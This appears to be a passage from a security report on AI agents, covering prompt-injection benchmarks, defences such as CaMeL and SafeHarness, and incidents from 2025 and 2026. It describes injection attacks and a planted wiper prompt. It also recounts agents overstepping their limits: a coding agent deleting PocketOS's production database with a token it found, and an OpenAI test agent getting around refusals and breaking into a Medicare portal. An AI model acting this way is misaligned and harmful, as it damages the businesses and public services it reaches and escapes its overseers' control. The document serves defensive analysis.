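Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests. Haiku 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly when operating graphical screens. That matters to a hospital whose agent has to click through an old records system that offers no other connection.

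Fifteen attempts is not many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in an earlier Gray Swan test, attackers' success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts against Opus 5 were independent, which is only a rough assumption, a 0.2% chance of success per attempt would give attackers about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The 1,130 attacks also appear to be a fixed collection, and Nasr and colleagues found that results from such collections can be badly misleading.

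Extra safeguards around the model helped in Anthropic's browser tests. The Decoder reports that attacks succeeded against Opus 5 alone 3.7% of the time. None succeeded in 129 scenarios with Auto Mode, a product setting that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. With a sample of that size, attackers could still break up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. In an older Anthropic test that gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per browser scenario, safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. Filters can therefore add useful protection to a resistant model, even though determined attackers have broken many filters tested on their own. An institution that builds its own agent on the same model gets this protection only if it adds comparable safeguards.

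Buyers can't yet compare all suppliers this way. VentureBeat compared safety documents for models from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of agent work. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks on connectors, which link a model to other services. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.x in its safety documents, although Google DeepMind's later study with automated attackers has partly filled that gap.

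### Whether better models make structural controls unnecessary

These improvements support a reasonable argument against structural controls. Permission checks take staff time and block some useful work, so once injections rarely succeed, the checks may do more harm than good. If a benefits office received 1,000 hostile letters a year and its model obeyed 0.2% of them, it would expect two diverted payments. If preventing those meant phoning 20,000 claimants who really had changed banks, the calls would take over 3,300 hours at ten minutes each.

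The average of two is misleading, though, because failures can cluster. An attacker who finds one wording that works can put it in every letter, so the office might lose no payments in most years and hundreds in one. A simple rule in the payments system, such as a hold when several claims switch to the same account, would prevent some of those losses without any phone calls.

The 0.2% figure also comes from one leading model on one benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate after 15 attempts was ten times that of Opus 5, and many institutions run smaller models that are easier to deceive. Attackers benefit from better models too, as Kurakin and colleagues found when they changed the model that generated their attacks. OpenAI has said that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection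 in LLM Agents*). Permission limits also contain the damage from a model's own mistakes, which better resistance to injection doesn't prevent.

Better models are a good reason to relax checks on work that is easy to reverse, such as sorting mail, but not to let an agent change prescriptions or payment details unchecked.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced CaMeL in *Defeating prompt injections by design* (2025). CaMeL fixes the steps of a task before the agent reads anything that a stranger could have written. For example, suppose a clerk asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from a supplier:

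1. A planning model sees the clerk's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. To extract the details, the interpreter gives the invoice to a reading model that has no tools. This model can return values but can't request an action.
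4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against the organisation's policy.

An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step that emails the customer list, because the planning model never receives the invoice. The hidden text can still corrupt a value, for instance by supplying a fraudster's account number. CaMeL would then run the steps the clerk wanted but pay the wrong person. To stop that payment, the organisation needs a policy that accepts account numbers only from its own supplier register.

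Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which would nearly triple the model costs of a typical task. It probably completed fewer tasks partly because it plans in advance. If a clerk asks an agent to do whatever a manager's email says, the steps depend on the email, but CaMeL is designed to keep such text away from the planning model.

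CaMeL's threat model excludes some real harms. Its developers demonstrated side channels, in which information leaks through a program's behaviour instead of the data it sends. If a program contacts an outside laboratory only for patients with a certain diagnosis, the laboratory learns the diagnosis from being contacted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features of Python, such as its error handling, make it hard to guarantee in advance where information will flow. The labels can also be wrong from the start. If the clerk pastes a stranger's text into the request, CaMeL labels it as the clerk's own.

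Organisations would have to rewrite an existing agent to use CaMeL. Progent, another structural design, is easier to add because it checks each tool call against rules without changing the agent's code. The Progent paper reports that it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested these designs mainly against fixed attacks, the same method that made the 12 broken defences look strong. They ran an adaptive test of Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly weak open model. Progent reduced the average success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get past Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used only one template for that attack and describe the result as a single small data point.

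Structural controls should still resist attacks better than filters. An attacker who has deceived the model must also find a harmful action that the rules permit, and more persuasive wording doesn't change the rules. This reasoning is weaker when a model writes the rules, as it can in Progent, because an attacker may be able to influence that model. Structural controls also don't help when the rules are too loose. For example, an agent allowed to email anyone can send a patient's record to a stranger without breaking any rule.

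### SafeHarness's four layers

SafeHarness, which Lin and colleagues published in April 2026, lets the agent choose its steps as it goes and adds checks to the harness at four points in the execution loop. Some checks are ordinary code, and others use another language model.

Before text reaches the agent, the filtering layer removes invisible characters and searches for known injection phrases. If it finds one, a separate model rewrites the passage to keep the facts and drop the commands. The layer also gives each passage a provenance tag that records its source and how far to trust it. By default, the rewriting model runs only after a phrase matches, so a hidden instruction in ordinary business language can reach the agent unchanged. An optional setting sends all text to the rewriting model, at extra cost.

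The verification layer checks each tool call the agent requests. Rules give the call a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the tool and its arguments. The layer normally approves scores below 0.3, blocks scores of 0.7 or more and sends the rest to a judge model, which labels the call safe, uncertain or unsafe. If the label is uncertain, the layer prompts the judge again to assess whether the call more likely came from the user's intention or from an injection. The layer also uses the provenance tags, so that after the agent reads untrusted text, its next call goes to the judge even if the risk score is low.

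The permission layer issues a token for each tool at the start of a session. In the tests, a token expired after ten minutes or 50 uses. The harness checks the token before the verification layer runs, so the judge doesn't run if the agent lacks permission. The permission layer also checks that nobody has altered the tools' descriptions since the organisation registered them. These tokens are narrower than a permanent password but still quite broad. If each call opened one patient's file, a single token could open 50 patients' files unless the records system imposed its own limit.

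The recovery layer saves a copy of the agent's files and memory every three steps. When the verification layer diagnoses an injection, the recovery layer restores the latest copy and reduces the agent's privileges. It disables destructive tools first, then network access, then command execution, and finally write access. After five consecutive safe steps, it restores one level of privilege.

Restoring files can't recall an email or a payment that has already gone out. The latest copy may also contain the planted text if the agent saved that text to memory before anyone detected the attack. Five safe steps is also a short probation period, since an attacker whose text remains in the agent's context might only have to wait for it to end.

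### What the 38% and 42% reductions mean

Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 safety-critical tasks in simulated environments, taken from Agent-SafetyBench. They ran DeepSeek-V3.2 in two modes and three harness designs, with five types of attack and with no attack. They report average reductions of about 38% in unsafe behaviour and 42% in attack success, compared with unprotected agents. These relative reductions equal about 21 and 22 percentage points. The table shows averages across the six combinations of mode and harness, calculated from their results.

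| Protection | Unsafe behaviour | Attack success | Tasks with a meaningful response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.3% | 52.1% | 93.2% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 43.1% | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| Filter on input and output | 50.2% | 47.6% | 93.3% |
| Pattern detection and a check of the agent's reasoning | 49.5% | 46.8% | 93.2% |
| SafeHarness | 33.5% | 30.4% | 90.2% |

SafeHarness did best, but about 30% of attacks still succeeded by this measure. Safety instructions in the prompt, which add almost no overhead, reduced attack success by half as much as SafeHarness did. Their relative performance might differ against adaptive attackers, who easily defeated the prompt-based defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

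The table's label "attack success" is also misleading, because it measures the share of attacked tasks in which the agent behaved unsafely, whether or not the attack was the reason. Many tasks in the benchmark ask for something the agent should refuse, such as deleting a system directory, so unprotected agents behaved unsafely in about 44% of tasks even without an attack. Attacks raised this to 52%. With SafeHarness, the figure was about 30% with or without an attack.

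Most of the 42% reduction therefore came from preventing unsafe actions that no attacker had caused, which supports the case that structural controls help with ordinary mistakes. SafeHarness also removed nearly all of the average increase that attacks caused, but it did badly against one type, fabricated conversation histories. Under that attack, agents that build up their own memory behaved unsafely in about 54% of tasks, compared with about 33% without an attack.

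In two of the three harness designs, SafeHarness only slightly reduced the amount of work completed. In the third, where a second agent criticises the first, the share of attacked tasks with a meaningful response fell from 86.5% to 77.9% in DeepSeek's faster mode. Lin and colleagues attribute this to SafeHarness blocking unsafe work, and the share of attacked tasks completed safely did rise, from 48.1% to 59.4%. But meaningful responses also fell without an attack, from 81.5% to 69.5%. The correct response to 63% of tasks in the full benchmark is to refuse, whereas most requests in a hospital are legitimate, so wrongly blocked actions could be a bigger problem there than these results suggest. SafeHarness also needs extra model calls whenever a request goes to the judge.

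The attacks in the test were fairly easy to recognise. At least one contained a stock phrase that the filtering layer looks for. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who adapt to SafeHarness, and that the judge models may share blind spots. Given the results for other detectors, adaptive attackers would probably get past the rewriting model and the judge much more often. They would have more trouble with the tool tokens, which an agent can't get through persuasion.

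### Whether four layers are enough

Lin and colleagues argue that their four layers are sufficient because each of the four phases of the execution loop has one. But covering every phase doesn't show that the checks are good enough, and the 30% of attacked tasks that still ended in unsafe behaviour suggests that they aren't.

The layers also cover only the execution loop, so Lin and colleagues didn't design them to detect a model corrupted in training or swapped during distribution. The tool tokens would still block such a model from using unauthorised tools, but a backdoored bank agent could misdirect payments with the tools it is allowed to use.

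Retiring an agent also takes separate work. SafeHarness's tokens expire on their own, but the accounts and keys its tools use to reach other systems may last for years. Its memory store is append-only, so new entries don't overwrite old ones. This preserves evidence for investigators, but a bank that retires the agent would need another procedure to delete customers' details from the store.

### Controls before deployment and at retirement

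Fewer experiments have tested controls that act before an agent starts work or after it stops. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend many of these controls in a checklist, including signed datasets and scans of adapters. Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh (2026), in *LLM Scalability Risk for Agentic-AI and Model Supply Chain Security*, propose a "root of trust" that would use cryptographic checks to follow a model through its lifecycle. They based the design on existing literature, which can support it but can't show how often it would catch a tampered model in practice.

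A control that hasn't been tested in experiments may still work. The table lists ways an institution or developer could test six of these controls.

| Control | What it could do | What it would miss | A possible test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset provenance | Trace a poisoned document and remove others from the same source | Poison from a source that nobody suspects | Plant harmless marked documents and see how many the developer can trace |
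| Model signing | Reveal changes to the files after signing | Anything wrong before signing | Offer staff altered copies and count how many they load |
| Bill of materials | Show which systems contain a compromised component | Components that nobody listed | Name a component and time the search for every system that uses it |
| Safety retest after fine-tuning | Detect weaker refusals or weaker resistance to injection | Behaviour that needs an unknown trigger | Deliberately weaken some models and count how many the retest catches |
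| Revoking credentials | End a retired agent's access | Copies and accounts that nobody recorded | Try every old credential after retirement |
| Deleting memory | Remove stored text | Summaries, backups and anything in the weights | Plant marked facts, delete them, then search backups and question the replacement agent |

Model signing has the strongest case without a new experiment, because other software has relied on the same mathematics for decades. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the model's files and signs it with a private key. The buyer recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the signature using the developer's public key. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The uncertainties are practical, such as whether staff check the signature every time and whether the developer keeps the private key safe. If a hospital compresses the model, the new files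 won't match the original signature, so the hospital has to test and sign its own version.

A bill of materials lists a system's components, such as the base model, adapters, datasets and software libraries. It doesn't stop an attack, but if someone discovers a malicious adapter, a bank with 40 agents can use the list to find which of them use that adapter. Dataset provenance similarly lets a developer remove a hostile source after finding it, but it doesn't identify the 250 poisoned documents that were enough for the attack in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

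Controls that try to detect poisoning have a worse record. Nasr and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers broke published defences against poisoned data and backdoors. A clean poisoning scan is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, whereas a valid signature is strong evidence that nobody has altered the files since the developer signed them.

A safety retest can catch damage from fine-tuning if it uses enough requests. Suppose a bank's model refused 99% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 97% afterwards, so it now complies three times as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need about 770 requests for each version, assuming separate sets of requests. A test with 50 requests would probably miss it. The bank should also repeat its injection tests, because refusing a user's harmful request and ignoring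 an instruction in a document are different abilities.

Revoking credentials is easy to verify, because a system either accepts the old key or rejects it. The hard part is finding every key, including copies that the agent passed to sub-agents. Deleting memory is harder to verify, because summaries and derived rules can remain after the original memory is deleted.

Removing information from a model's weights is harder still. If a hospital has fine-tuned a model on patient records, clearing the agent's memory does not remove what the model learned from them. Developers have proposed unlearning methods, which are meant to remove particular material from a model without retraining it from scratch. Nasr and colleagues include these among the defences that later attacks have broken. To be sure that nothing learned from the records remains, the hospital would have to destroy every copy of the fine-tuned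 weights, then train again from the original model without the records.

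## What documented incidents show

Researchers test attacks and defences mostly on systems they build themselves. Incidents in working systems show which controls failed and what people lost, but the fullest accounts often come from companies with a reputation or a product to protect. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to reconstruct in some detail: a tampered coding assistant, a theft of access tokens that reached financial firms, a deleted production database, and a break-in at an Australian government website.

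Incidents like these can have three kinds of cause. The first is an attack, in which an outsider without authority deliberately gets into a system or changes what it does. The second is a mistake, in which a person or an agent does an assigned task wrongly, using access meant for that task. The third is an agent exceeding its task by taking a harmful step that neither its user nor an attacker asked for. The cause affects the remedy. For example, a model that ignored every injected instruction would still be dangerous if it looked for ways around a refusal on its own.

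### A malicious update to Amazon's coding assistant

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that Amazon Web Services (AWS) distributes as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, AWS sent users an official update that contained an attacker's instructions to wipe their computers. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* made the tampering public.

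According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), a person who claimed responsibility for the attack said they had submitted a proposed change to the extension's public code on 13 July. The automated service AWS used to build the software held a token for the code repository, and AWS found that the attacker had extracted this token through the build process. The token allowed its holder to change the code as well as read it, and AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes it as "inappropriately scoped". The attacker added malicious code, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0, which came out on 17 July.

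The code contained a plain-English prompt telling an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. An agent that obeyed would have used the developer's own permissions. AWS says that a syntax error stopped the code from running and that the code changed nothing in customers' systems. The attacker claimed to have made it defective on purpose, to expose what they called Amazon's AI "security theater", but there is only the attacker's word for this.

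SC Media reports that AWS learned of the tampering from security researchers, then replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. In its first public statement, on 23 July, AWS said only that someone had "attempted" an unapproved modification. In the bulletin as updated two days later, AWS said it had distributed the malicious code. McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, wrote that if the attacker was testing whether Amazon would admit what had happened, AWS had failed.

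Withdrawing version 1.84.0 stopped new installations, but the tampered code remained on machines that already had it until their owners updated. The extension had been installed more than 964,000 times, but that figure covers its whole history, not just the few days when the tampered version was available.

This was an outsider's attack on the supply chain, before any agent had read a document or called a tool. Most of it would have worked against ordinary software. The payload was new, because the attacker could write an order in English and leave the assistant to work out the commands. The underlying weakness also wasn't unique to one product. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) discloses that faulty settings in the same build service could have let an outsider gain administrative control of four other AWS code repositories. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud-security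 company Wiz, links that weakness to the earlier attack on Amazon Q.

### Stolen Drift tokens and the financial firms they reached

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its supplier, Salesloft, connected it to each company's other systems with OAuth tokens, which let one service use another without a password. Many companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records.

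Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole Drift OAuth tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott. From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export records from Salesforce. *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), says that the attackers took support cases, accounts, user details and sales records. They were looking for keys to other cloud services, which customers sometimes paste into support requests and which could enable further thefts. They also deleted the records of their queries to make detection harder.

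A Google analyst estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. The tokens gave the attackers direct access to the data, so they didn't need to deceive Drift's model. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that they didn't need a flaw in Salesforce either. Although the theft involved an AI product, it could have happened in the same way with any supplier that held such tokens.

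Customers learned what had happened in stages. On 20 August, Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. The alert didn't mention that the tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers who reconnected would have stopped further theft through Salesforce but had little reason to check what had already been taken. Google published its warning on 26 August. Two days later, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, extended the warning to every token stored in or connected to Drift, because the attackers had also compromised other connections. According to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*, these included connections to a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft revoked tokens, and Salesforce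 removed the app from its marketplace, but these steps could not recover the exported records.

Financial firms could be affected through their suppliers even if they had never used Drift. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, said in a *Cybersecurity Alert* that it knew of several affected suppliers that its members used. It notified the firms that used those suppliers or Salesloft. A broker that reviewed only its own AI tools would have missed this exposure, because the vulnerable connection belonged to another company.

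OneDigital, a US financial-services firm, gives some idea of how long the effects can last. PLANSPONSOR's *OneDigital Latest to Warn Clients of Salesforce Data Breach* reports that the firm began notifying Maine residents on about 8 April 2026, nearly eight months after the theft. The state filing covers only Maine and lists 73 affected residents. The notification letter, as quoted by FinSec Ledger, a small website on security in finance, says only that someone "potentially accessed and copied" data through the Drift compromise. OneDigital offered several months of free credit monitoring but advised customers to check their bank statements for one to two years.

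Similar incidents have followed at other suppliers. A later FINRA *Cybersecurity Alert* covers one at Gainsight, and another, from June 2026, concerns Klue, a sales-intelligence platform that detected a breach on 12 June. An extortion group gained access to customer data that Klue's clients held in Salesforce and other systems. The OneDigital and Klue cases both involved stolen records, not payments made by an agent, and neither company is a bank. The two cases are good evidence that financial firms depend on their suppliers' credentials, but weak evidence about how well banks control their own agents.

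### A coding agent deletes PocketOS's database

PocketOS, the company whose deleted database came up earlier as an example of broad permissions, makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the founder's account of what happened next:

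1. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It found another token in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send a deletion command to Railway, the company's cloud provider.
4. Railway's system deleted the volume (storage area) that held the production database.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

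Railway then recovered the database, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane announced the recovery by 27 April. The incident therefore caused a weekend of disruption and emergency work, not the permanent loss that the first reports described.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side and confirms the main facts. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, although people who deleted through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The two companies still disagree on several points.

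Crane says that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume deleted both, and quotes Railway's documentation to support this. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies elsewhere. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used. Either way, PocketOS could not restore a backup by itself without losing three months of data.

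Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit tokens, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones that cover a single workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design led users towards the broadest type. A narrower token might not have helped much, because if the domains belonged to the production system, a token for that system alone might still have been able to delete its database. PocketOS needed a token restricted to one kind of action, and Abdelwahab mentions permissions that specific only for outside apps that a user authorizes.

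In practice, an agent's permissions include those of every credential it can find. Some people blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane replied, as quoted in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. He is right that nobody assigned the token to the agent, but the agent could read the developer's files, and the working token was in one of them.

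Crane relies heavily on what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, its reply listed the safety rules it had broken and attributed the deletion to a guess that it would affect only the staging environment. The reply is useful evidence that the rules were in the agent's context, but poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model asked to explain a failure will generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. Crane sensibly concludes that the systems receiving the agent's commands, rather than the prompt, should enforce the rules.

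The agent exceeded its task without being asked to delete anything, and no attacker was involved. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer, trying to repair a database that wouldn't start, had used the same command to delete one of two volumes and picked the wrong one. The customer's request for help, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), describes a mistaken action within granted permissions and doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the command deleted data permanently, with no grace period.

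The two deletions had different causes, but the same delay would have made both easy to reverse. Railway added it only after the PocketOS case, when *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface would also take 48 hours to become final. Abdelwahab claims that the issue "can't happen moving forward". That is fair for deleted volumes, but an agent with the same token might be able to do other damage that the delay wouldn't reverse, such as changing settings or overwriting the data inside a volume.

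### OpenAI's agent enters a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of its public products, and had given it a research task about medical spending. Services Australia, which runs the site, hadn't deployed the agent and had no contract or settings through which to restrict it.

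The portal publishes aggregate figures for researchers. According to the Australian government, the portal rejected some of the agent's requests, and the agent then found a way around the rejections. OpenAI later told Services Australia by email that the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model read patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything.

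Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026. Dates are in Australian time, so some accounts place the breach on 18 June.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
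| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for taking until 10 September to notify anyone. The criticism is fair, because OpenAI had known for at least 29 days. But the breach had gone unnoticed for up to 54 days before that, so earlier detection could have saved more time than earlier notification. Albanese also said that investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed it. The agency then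 took another five days to confirm the flaw and close the portal, during which anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

Official descriptions of the breach differ. A briefing for ministers on 18 September reported no evidence that anyone had accessed, altered or deleted "data", and rated the incident as low impact. In an email eight days earlier, OpenAI had already described its agent reading files and creating one. *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, published by Information Age, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson later said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The low-impact rating is probably reasonable for what the agent took, but it is less reassuring about the flaw, which let a stranger run instructions on a government server.

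Accounts of the agent's activity on other websites also changed. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's dealings with three other public bodies appeared "entirely normal". One was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Information Age's timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data there. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

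OpenAI's agent exceeded its task without being instructed to. For Services Australia, the effect was the same as an outsider's attack, and the remedies are the familiar ones of fixing the flaw, monitoring the server for unusual activity and retiring old systems. The portal was a legacy service, and the responsible minister has asked for its data to move to a newer government site. OpenAI had different things to fix, including what an agent under test could reach on the internet and how quickly somebody would notice if it misbehaved. OpenAI's failure occurred during testing, before the model had any users, so controls that begin at launch would have come too late.

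### The October hearing

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he called the company's response "not good enough". He said that OpenAI had wanted more of the facts before contacting the people affected, and that it would now notify them even with partial information. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said OpenAI had chosen a public inbox because staff saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for a technical contact.

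Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for improper internet use. As evidence, he said the company had notified New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days. Monitoring lets people respond sooner, but it doesn't by itself keep an agent out. Unless this hack was older and only its discovery was new, another agent got into a government system after OpenAI tightened its precautions.

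### What the perimeter and content filters could see

The four cases put the two older kinds of defence in very different positions.

| Case | What the perimeter saw | What a content filter could have caught | What might have limited the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Q | An official update from a trusted supplier | The order to wipe the computer, but only if the filter scanned the extension's own code | A token that couldn't change the code; a human review before release |
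| Salesloft Drift | Valid tokens from an approved app | Nothing, because the attackers bypassed the chat agent | Access to fewer records; an alert on bulk exports |
| PocketOS | A valid token and a correctly formed command | Little, because deletion is a normal command | A token limited to domains; a delay before deletion; separate backups |
| Medicare portal | Refused requests, then a request that exploited a flaw | Nothing at the portal; OpenAI could have screened the agent's tool calls | A repaired or retired portal; limits on the agent's internet access |

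In the first three cases, most of the harm depended on a valid credential. Narrower tokens would have helped, but to different degrees. Drift needed some access to customer records to function, so a strict limit would have reduced the theft without preventing it. The domain token at PocketOS, by contrast, would have served its purpose without permission to delete a database.

The Medicare breach was a failure of perimeter security. The agent had no credential for the portal, and a properly secured server would have kept it out, as it would a human intruder. Kwon described the method as "not super-sophisticated". Agents can increase the danger from ordinary flaws, even for organisations that don't use them. A researcher who is refused access by a statistics website will usually give up or send an email, but when a company runs a very large number of automated tests, a few of its agents may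 keep trying to get in.

### Whether patient data has been exposed

No agent is confirmed to have exposed patient data in these incidents. The Medicare case comes closest because of the agency involved, but the portal held aggregate statistics, and neither OpenAI nor Services Australia reported evidence that the agent had opened individual records. Much of that assurance comes from OpenAI's own review, and Services Australia was still checking its logs against OpenAI's account when it briefed ministers.

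To confirm a breach of patient data, investigators would have to establish which records an agent opened and who received the information. Suppose an AI office assistant breaks a hospital's rules by summarising an email the hospital has labelled confidential. If only the doctor who wrote the email sees the summary, no patient's details have reached anyone new. The same fault would be much more serious if the assistant showed the summary to the whole department.

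Attackers have also stolen health data on a large scale with no reported involvement of AI agents. Cyprus Mail's list of earlier Australian breaches includes a 2022 breach at the health insurer Medibank, which compromised the data of about 9.7 million people, and a 2024 attack on the electronic prescription service MediSecure, which exposed the data of about 12.9 million. Hospitals that add agents to their records systems already face this risk.

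### What case reports can't show

A handful of cases can show that a type of failure is possible but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many agents were running, how many tasks they carried out or how many other failures went unreported. The surveys described earlier don't provide a reliable rate either, since their incident rates range from 35% to 99%.

The number of publicly known incidents depends on how many happen, how many organisations detect, and how many they disclose. If 1,000 incidents happened in a year, and organisations detected 30% of them and disclosed 10% of those, the public would hear of 30. If organisations detected 60% the next year, the public would hear of 60, even though agents had become no more dangerous. Similarly, a fall in reports could mean that agents are safer or that organisations are disclosing less.

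Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI found the breach only because it searched its old records after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The search covered about 50 petabytes of data and was costing more than $500,000 a day, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Most organisations have far fewer records to search, but they can't carry out such a search unless they keep detailed logs of their agents.

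Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. This is some evidence that its agents breached these sites less often than the other company's, or not at all. The findings don't allow a fair comparison, because the two companies may have run different tests, given their agents different internet access, and searched for breaches in different ways.

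Organisations also have reasons to keep quiet about incidents. Three days after Services Australia took the portal offline, its head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publicise the breach without the other's consent. A short silence can be justified while investigators check for other damage, but such an agreement could keep an incident from the public indefinitely. The PocketOS case became famous because the company's founder posted about it while his customers were in trouble. The other Railway customer's deletion, which involved the same command, is known only from a support forum.

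Incident databases can make cases easier to find, but they inherit mistakes from their sources and sometimes add new ones. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. One of them, *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), credits "safeguards" with preventing damage, whereas AWS attributes the lack of damage to a syntax error in the attacker's code. Anyone who relied on the summary would wrongly conclude that a control had stopped the attack. The summary also says that the update exposed nearly a million users, apparently a misreading of the extension's total installations.

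The summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes significant data loss but doesn't mention the recovery. An article in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives 24 April, which fits Crane's account. The wrong date is harmless, but counting these entries by cause or by amount of data lost could give seriously misleading results.

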